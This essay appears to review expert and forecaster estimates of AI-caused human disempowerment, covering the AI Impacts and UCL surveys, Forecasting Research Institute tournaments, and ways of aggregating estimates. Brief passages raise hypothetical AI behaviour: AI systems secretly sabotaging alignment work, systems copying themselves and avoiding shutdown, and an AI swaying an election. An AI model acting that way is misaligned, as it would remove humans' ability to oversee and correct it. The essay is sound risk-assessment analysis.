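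Because most people own little capital, Davidson thinks power is much more likely to end up with a few people than to be lost by everyone. Perhaps a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the most important countries. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose power, and they would be few enough to agree on how to prevent it. Davidson guesses that every human losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Someone who puts a misaligned takeover at 10% might therefore put the gradual route at about 1%, for a total of 11%, far below the 28% in the example.

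In an online discussion of the paper, Greenblatt similarly expected shareholders and board members to hold on to power out of self-interest. Defenders of the argument replied that chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them, and that a company whose managers took days to decide would lose to one whose AI decided in seconds. Greenblatt agreed that people would hand over the decisions, but he thought the important question was who would ultimately get to spend the profits, which owners can keep without making decisions.

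Much of this dispute is about whether keeping humans in control sets a group back once or every year. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and only one insists on human control. If it loses a tenth of its resources once, and the groups then grow equally fast, it keeps 47% of the total indefinitely. If it instead loses a tenth relative to the other group every year, its share drops to 11% after 20 years and 0.5% after 50. Greenblatt expects something closer to a one-time loss. One of the paper's authors conceded to him that making AI systems do what their designers intend might be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, but worried that races to the bottom would continue on many levels. That author thinks people may be fine if coordinating is easy, but could otherwise knowingly let themselves be disempowered.

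Davidson also tried to make the best case for the argument, and found it more convincing than he had expected. His version has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms selling specialised products. The AI systems do not seek power, but they are slightly misaligned, and firms gain an advantage by using them anyway. People come to believe that an AI has a right to pursue its own pointless projects, partly because this belief justifies what they are already doing. They prefer AI systems that play down the danger. A sensible minority invests its money and keeps some control, but its share shrinks too.

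This version depends on the slight misalignment lasting, and Davidson has doubts about that too, because millions of very fast AI researchers would be working on alignment throughout. If they were aligned well enough to help, they would probably solve the problem. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI systems that seek power.

### Whether people could turn back

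A slow process gives people time to respond. Davidson points out that they would understand the problem much better once it had begun, could use AI to help solve it, and would have an enormous incentive to do so if everyone was losing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes things worse. A society that sees itself losing control might organise against AI, split into countries with very different policies, or fight over the issue. The loss of control could therefore take different courses or be reversed.

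That seems right as a criticism of any account in which people lose power smoothly, but resistance can also fail. Protesters whose labour nobody needs have less leverage than past strikers had, and a country that slows down may fall behind one that does not. A forecaster can account for this by splitting the second term into two probabilities. A 20% chance of permanent gradual loss could be the product of a 50% chance that people lose most of their influence at some point and a 40% chance that, if they do, they never get it back. Jedlička's argument bears on both numbers, since resistance might prevent the loss or reverse it.

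The 80,000 Hours profile describes itself as very uncertain about how likely the various scenarios are. It lists four reasons why someone might consider the problem less pressing:

- If humanity avoids the other risks from AI, advanced AI may help solve this one by default.
- AI systems that are not scheming against people may be very unlikely to contribute to an existential catastrophe.
- There may be no good solutions.
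- Gradual disempowerment might not be an existential catastrophe, because the resulting future could be good or nearly as good as the alternatives.

Only the first two are reasons for a lower probability. The third is about whether the problem is worth working on, and the fourth is about how bad the outcome would be. Someone could accept the third and fourth and still put the probability of gradual disempowerment at 90%.

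### Telling more human power from less

How much people use AI is weak evidence of whether they have lost power. In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, observes that if everyone uses AI to write all their code, they have not necessarily lost power, and many would say they had gained it. The number of decisions that AI makes is weak evidence too, because a person who delegates the dull ones may have more control over the rest. But people also need to understand what they control. In Krueger's example, someone given a remote control for the universe has gained little if nobody tells them what the buttons do.

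Krueger suggests checking whether people can predict how a system will behave, asking them whether they feel disempowered, and interviewing people who use AI in a particular job. He also suggests sending human overseers deliberately bad decisions to see whether they notice. The table applies these ideas to a few cases and adds another test, a temporary shutdown.

| Observation | More human power if | Less human power if | Possible test |
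|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes all of a company's code | Engineers understand the result and can change it | Nobody knows what the code will do | Ask engineers to predict its behaviour before it runs |
| Officials approve almost every AI recommendation | The advice is good and they would reject bad advice | They would sign anything | Plant errors among the recommendations |
| An artist makes every picture with AI | The artist can produce the picture they had in mind | The artist can only pick from what appears | Ask for a specific picture and compare |
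| AI runs a city's services | Staff could take over again | Services would collapse without it | Switch the AI off for a day, with warning |

Self-reports are probably the weakest of these indicators. A politician who repeats an AI's advice all day may feel in charge, particularly if the advice keeps helping them win elections. Deference doesn't prove that someone has lost power either. *Who's in Charge?* treats it as harmless in itself and asks whether it leaves people with distorted beliefs or with value judgments that are not really their own.

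*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture, and parts of it run into Krueger's problem. One part falls whenever AI's share of cultural production rises, even if people direct the AI well. Another measures how many decisions about what audiences see have meaningful human oversight. Oversight counts as meaningful only if a person has the authority to override the algorithm and records show that people do so more often than some minimum rate. But a low rate may mean that the algorithm is good, and a required minimum gives reviewers a reason to reject a few sound decisions just to meet it. Testing reviewers with planted errors avoids this difficulty because the tester knows which decisions are wrong.

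Even a reviewer who catches every planted error may have little power. A commenter on Krueger's post noted that institutions sometimes respond slowly to failures their staff have correctly identified, or refuse to respond for fear of liability. A better test would therefore continue until somebody had corrected the decision.

Like the indicators, the forecasts need testing. Duvenaud is working with Alec Radford, who helped create OpenAI's GPT models, on language models trained only on text from before a cutoff such as 1930. The researchers can check how well such a model predicts the headlines of 1940 and improve their method before asking a present-day model to forecast 2035.

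## Surveying experts and reading their answers

A single expert's estimate depends heavily on who the expert is. Carlsmith's six premises gave a probability of 5% with his own credences and 69% with Soares's. Researchers have therefore surveyed hundreds or thousands of experts at a time. In January 2024, one of these surveys led to headlines about a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, although none of its questions was about extinction alone.

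### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 to take a survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people answered, or 15% of those with a working email address. The group offered each respondent $50. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid giving people who worried about AI a special reason to reply.

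AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or the time frame.

| Cause and horizon in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no horizon | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no horizon | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
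| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. Limiting the question to the next 100 years lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, so most respondents who expect a catastrophe seem to expect it within a century.

The outcome in these questions is closer to disempowerment than to extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. She suspects it was a small part, because some of them wrote about other outcomes in their comments. The headlines therefore probably overstated how likely researchers think extinction is. The figures may also understate P(disempowerment), since a respondent could reasonably decide that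 living safely but without control, as in Yampolskiy's zoo, is not "similarly severe" to dying.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. According to the *FAQ*, the results were due soon, but its blog still listed none in January 2026. The 2023 answers remain the main source on what AI researchers as a group think, but they are three years old and come from people who had been using GPT-4 for about half a year.

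### A narrower question with a higher answer

Extinction caused by human inability to control AI systems is one form of extinction caused by AI advances. The second question covers only some of the outcomes in the first, so its answer should be the same or lower, but the median was twice as high.

Nobody saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views. Chance is unlikely to explain the 3.2 percentage point difference between their means. If the wording made no difference, two random groups of this size would differ by that much less than once in a hundred times. The medians were also 5% and 10% in the 2022 survey, which had far fewer respondents.

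The doubling exaggerates the gap. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* that people answer in round numbers and hardly anyone says 7%. If 49% of a group say 10% or more, the median is likely to be 5%, but if 51% do, it is 10%. On the control question, 51.4% of respondents said 10% or more. Mowshowitz puts the real median at about 8%. The means, which rounding affects less, differ by a fifth.

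Mowshowitz offers two possible explanations for the rest of the gap. One is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. In the classic experiment, people read about an outspoken woman who cares about social justice, and many thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Losing control of AI is likewise a specific story, while "future AI advances" could mean anything. The other is that the control question reminded respondents of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked. In that case the higher answer is the better considered one, and the group that saw the broad question should have given a probability at least as high.

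Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst category received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. That mean might be expected to exceed the 16% mean for extinction or disempowerment, because the category sounds broader and respondents were asked to assume that such AI would exist. Their answers may be consistent, since some respondents may not consider disempowerment extremely bad. But having to divide 100% among five categories probably also lowers the share given to the last one.

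Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A separate group, asked when machines could do the same for every occupation, gave a 50% chance by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, so the answers probably don't reflect settled views of the future.

Many respondents probably worked out a number on the spot instead of reporting one they already had. If so, we can learn little about the risk from the difference between 5% and 10%, or from a change of a few points from one year to the next. The answers are better evidence for the looser claim that a typical AI researcher in 2023 took the danger seriously but thought it improbable.

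Interpreting these surveys depends on respondents meaning roughly what they wrote. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who believes the risk is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. She adds that nobody has yet repeated the experiment, and that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers, with a median of 9%. Her argument about rounding is persuasive only for respondents who already had a number in mind and didn't make one up to fit the question.

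### The people who did not answer

Some researchers thought the survey would exaggerate the danger however it was worded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some made respondents assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. The question with five boxes does require that assumption, but the three in the table do not.

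Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Naming a mechanism might not have produced the result he wanted, since the question about control came closest to naming one and received the highest answers.

Other critics objected that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations in the effective altruism movement. Grace answers that such funding is easy to get, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias.

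Dietterich's refusal points to a more serious problem, which is that people who find the questions silly may not respond. Grace's team compared 369 people who responded with 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, women 66%, and authors with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had correctly guessed that busy senior people would ignore the email. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) shows that the senior people who replied had similar opinions to respondents overall. Among those with at least 1,000 citations, 59.0% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. Among those with over 20 years in their field, the share was 48.0%.

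None of these checks can reveal what the other 85% believe, and the median could move without much difference between the two groups. Suppose 48.6% of the people who did not respond would have given an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, about nine points fewer than among those who did. The share among everyone contacted would then be

0.15 × 0.578 + 0.85 × 0.486 ≈ 0.50,

and any lower share would bring the overall median below 5%.

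Grace's best reply to the charge of bias is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5%, so worried activists cannot have produced the result. But this also means that the figure comes partly from people who had barely considered the question. Still, more than 1,500 published AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so it is false that nobody who works on AI is worried, even if everyone who did not respond disagrees with them.

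### Asking what worries researchers most

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries and seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. The team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Karanam calls the result a "clear corrective" to media hype about extinction.

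The 3.4% leaves out some answers about losing control. Alignment and control came up in 4.0% of responses, and disempowerment, which the team defined as a loss of human agency or meaning because of automation, came up in 1.0%. Some responses fell into more than one category, so the share in at least one of the three is between 4.0% and 8.4%. This is still a small minority, although no single worry appeared in more than about a tenth of responses.

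The two surveys are compatible because a person's greatest worry need not be their only one. A researcher can give AI a 5% chance of ending human control and still worry most about misinformation, which is already spreading. When AI Impacts asked about 11 specific dangers, false information also drew the most concern, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Karanam's evidence shows that extinction is not what most AI researchers think of first, but it doesn't show that they consider it very unlikely, so the headline "Our survey suggests not" is too strong.

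A question that mentions extinction suggests the idea to people. An open question avoids that bias but introduces another, because it misses beliefs that people do not happen to mention. Karanam values the answers as a guide to what researchers worry about, not as predictions, which seems fair because the researchers were not asked for predictions.

Grace criticises the UCL team's methods. Its response rate was 4%, against 15% for AI Impacts. She writes that the team chose whom to contact by a process that outsiders cannot check, does not seem to report any attempt to measure non-response bias, and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. These criticisms are reasonable, but she is defending her own survey, which could easily be biased too, because neither team can know much about the researchers who did not respond.

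### A survey of people who already worry

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer, 5%, was as high as the median answer from researchers in 2023. The highest was 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

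People rarely spend their careers on a danger they consider negligible, so this group was almost certain to give a high number. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and one critic complained that they had picked people partly for sharing a particular outlook, given them essays by its best-known supporters, and then presented their agreement as the view of the field. An organiser accepted that the event drew on people with a shared focus but doubted that the essays had changed many answers. Selection also affects the group's beliefs about timing. The leaders' median date for a 50% chance of AI that can do over 90% of the jobs of 2025 was 2033, and someone who expected such AI in 2100 would have been less likely to enter the field.

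The question also did not mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be hard to bring about and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Their answer is therefore not an estimate of the probability that AI disempowers humanity.

Comments from other respondents show that they were not all estimating the same outcome. One did not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. Another excluded a deliberate handover to AI successors that kept many human values. Dung's definition, read literally, includes both futures, so these two respondents might have given higher numbers if they had used it. A third put extinction below 10% and disempowerment much higher, but added that disempowerment might not be bad. The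 respondent who mentioned nuclear war found disempowerment hard to define and wondered how far most people control their own time today. The 25% is therefore the median of answers to several different questions, and readers can't tell from the published summary how much of the spread comes from disagreement about the future.

### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to identify the beliefs behind experts' probability estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements rather than giving a probability, and their answers fell into two broad groups.

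People in the first group see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second group see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. This is close to Bales's distinction between ability and ambition. Two experts could agree about how capable AI will become and still disagree about whether it will have goals of its own.

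Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Respondents who knew these ideas were more worried on average, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

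The evidence that scepticism comes mainly from ignorance of the arguments is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which means the two answers share about 5% of their variation. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Field also had each respondent read one of four short passages, three of which warned about technology, and found no clear effect on their views. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, one would expect reading the arguments to make more difference, although a passage that takes under five minutes to read is a weak test.

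A longer encounter with the arguments did change some people's answers. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions from the audience, all in about an hour. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. They used AI Impacts' broad question but told people to assume that AI companies would go ahead "largely unimpeded".

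The median was 50% before the talk and 70% afterwards. The 20-point rise overstates the effect, because people chose among seven ranges and the authors used the midpoint of each. The mean rose by only six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and six moved down. Newcomers were the most likely to move. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Among the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down.

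The audience's starting point may be more informative than the change. Before hearing anything, these people gave a median ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they were told to assume unimpeded development, which made their estimates conditional. The answer ranges may also have affected the result. Only two of the seven were below 20%, and the lowest covered everything under 5%, so someone who put the risk at one in a million had to pick the same option as someone who put it at 4%.

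The change is hard to interpret. No comparison group heard a different talk, and people who have just listened to a speaker may want to please him, even anonymously. The speaker also co-wrote the study. Still, newcomers' estimates seem to depend a good deal on whom they heard last. A talk by LeCun might well have moved them the other way.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put P(disempowerment) at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is

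(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 90) / 5 ≈ 23%.

A newspaper could accurately report either that a typical expert gives a 5% chance or that experts give a 23% chance on average. The last expert's answer accounts for 18 of those 23 percentage points.

A third method uses odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, and 90% gives odds of 9. To find the geometric mean of the odds, one multiplies all five together and takes the fifth root:

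(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.065.

Converting these odds back to a probability gives 0.065 / 1.065, or about 6%. This method gives a change from 0.1% to 1% about as much weight as a change from 1% to 10%, whereas the first change hardly affects the mean.

The next table shows what happens when one of the two most extreme experts becomes more extreme.

| Method | Original answers | 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 90% becomes 99% |
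|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 23% | 23% | 25% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6% | 1.6% | 10% |

Neither change affects the median, so it describes the typical expert well but doesn't show how worried the minority is. The mean is the right answer for someone who thinks that one of the five is correct and has no idea which. But someone who doubts that anyone could justify 90% should not let the expert who gave that answer contribute most of the total. The geometric mean of odds gives confident experts a lot of influence in both directions, which makes sense only if their confidence is justified. It also fails if anyone answers 0%, because the product is then zero whatever the others answer. In a survey like that of AI Impacts, where Grace suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent, the result would depend mostly on how the analyst replaced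 the zeros.

Combining several surveys also requires choosing how to weight them. Even if the leaders surveyed in 2026 and the researchers surveyed in 2023 had answered the same question, counting every person equally would give a mean of 17%, because the 1,321 researchers far outnumber the 59 leaders, while counting each survey equally would give 25%. Which weighting is better depends on whether the leaders know more about the risk or only worry about it more, and the answers can't settle that.

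### Questions to ask of any survey

In November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked which pace over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 35% chose slower progress and 38% chose faster. Opinion may have changed a great deal in three years, but different questions or different people could also produce such a gap. A reader who wants to know how much a survey says about P(disempowerment) can ask:

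- Whom did the researchers contact, how many answered, and did people know the subject before deciding whether to take part?
- Did the question ask for a probability, a preference or a worry? A person who wants AI companies to slow down may be thinking of jobs.
- Which outcome, horizon and condition did it state, and did it cover only AI or every possible cause?
- Could respondents write any number, including one far below 1%, or did they have to choose from a list?
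- Did another group answer a slightly different version, and do the two sets of answers make sense together?
- Is the headline figure a median, a mean or the share of people above some threshold, and how far apart were the individual answers?
- When did people answer, and what could AI systems do at the time?

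## Comparing expert estimates with trained forecasters

People who answer a survey lose nothing by giving a careless number. Forecasting tournaments try to make participants more careful by rewarding accuracy, asking for written reasons and having them argue with one another. Organisers can also invite superforecasters. When superforecasters disagree with AI experts, as they did with Carlsmith about his premises, a record of past forecasts might help readers decide whom to believe.

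### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity, including AI. Hadshar describes a four-stage process in which participants made forecasts and then refined them in teams. They wrote down their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good ones.

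The institute could not pay anyone for being right about 2100, because nobody will know who was right until then. For questions that run beyond 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' answers best earned the highest scores. The hope is that people who are good at this are also good at predicting events. Some evidence suggests that the two skills go together on short-run questions, but nobody knows whether they do over decades.

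The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table shows the median probabilities that 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts gave for AI causing each.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
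| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction is about eight times as high. Estimates on the public forecasting site Metaculus at the time fell between the two groups', at about 4% for catastrophe and 1.9% for extinction, though the definitions may have differed. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

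After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters had given AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, so their original estimate seems to have been low partly because they expected AGI to come late. But much of the apparent rise may come from the wording, because the new question did not say that AI had to cause the extinction, and superforecasters in the tournament had already put extinction from all causes at 1%.

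The institute also paid people for persuading others, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) blamed the format. One doubted ever having changed a belief in a comment thread, and another felt no connection to a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

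Figures in those comments also suggest that the experts were an unusual group. About 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the disagreement may therefore be between people inside and outside effective altruism, rather than between specialists and generalists.

People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth of AI experts, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% instead of 3%. This only weakly supports the low estimates because that top fifth was just five people. The superforecasters also outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting what experts would say.

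### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the tournament's third percentile. But individual forecasters did not beat simple formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not clearly beat the trend formula.

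Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute compared their forecasts with results on three standard tests of language models and with the date when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups were most surprised by the Olympiad result, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

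The experts did better on AI but worse on green hydrogen, which cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts seem to have expected faster technical progress in general, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen. The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they appear, because one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, could explain most of them.

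The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of each long-term risk. The track record therefore gives little reason to prefer either the experts' 3% estimate for extinction or the superforecasters' 0.38%. More questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

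### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 22 people that the institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why the two sides disagreed. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 were worried about AI, and the team found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. People from opposite sides talked by video every two weeks and tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

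Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study's narrow definition included extinction and a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions contributed little to this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously.

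Each side could summarise the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. The sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and require many things to go wrong, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants thought survival would require many things to go right. They also pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

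The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The next table shows the probability that the median member of each group gave to some of these events, and to existential catastrophe if each one happened. The groups' initial medians for existential catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
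|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid being switched off | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
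| AI deliberately sways a democratic election on its own | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |

Each side would pay most attention to people like themselves. If alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change. The sceptics would be ten times as worried if superforecasters changed their minds. They would also respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, whereas the concerned group would care more about progress in alignment research. Some popular subjects of debate, including whether AI speeds up American economic growth before 2030, made no difference to the median person on either side.

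Of these questions, whether evaluators would find these abilities was expected to bring the two sides closest together, but the effect was small. A typical pair of opponents started 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer was expected to narrow that gap by only about one point. Most of that reduction comes from the case in which evaluators find nothing and the concerned person becomes slightly less worried. The sceptics would become much more worried if evaluators did find these abilities, but they thought this very unlikely.

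A very low estimate also limits how much a consistent person can expect to change it. Someone at 0.1% cannot think there is a 20% chance that they will be at 1% in 2030, because that possibility alone would contribute

0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002,

or 0.2%, to their present estimate. The chance can be at most 10%.

### The same dispute over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Besides extinction, these harms included AI halving the human population or making people so unhappy that they rate their lives below 4 out of 10 on average.

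| When at least one of these harms happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over centuries. For the period before 2100, the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of more than 150 for existential catastrophe, but are within a factor of five for the wider range of harms.

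The sceptics, like the concerned group, thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100. Their median probability was 90%, compared with the concerned group's 88%. But the sceptics expected robots to lag behind, some important tasks to keep needing people, and companies or governments to hold back from using AI. They gave a 20% chance that such AI would exist by 2100 without being in wide use, while the concerned group gave 4%. Underestimating how capable AI would become therefore does not by itself explain why the sceptics were so calm.

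### Forecasts from 2026

Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. A single median therefore does not show much of the doubt, even among people who gave similar answers.

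In the panel's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament. It asked for separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress to 2030. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. In the rapid case, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe this century to AI.

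The panel thought much smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters are therefore willing to predict harm from AI in general. Some panellists thought such events would serve as warnings and lead to protective measures before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

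To combine the two conditional estimates into one overall figure, a reader needs the probability of each kind of progress. The LEAP survey instead asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description in 2030. An early report mistakenly presented the answers as probabilities, with 23% for rapid progress by 2030 and 28% for slow, and the institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the mistake. An expected share and a probability can be very different. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think that candidate is 90% likely to win. Multiplying the 10% risk by 23% would therefore be wrong, even though both numbers come from the same panel.

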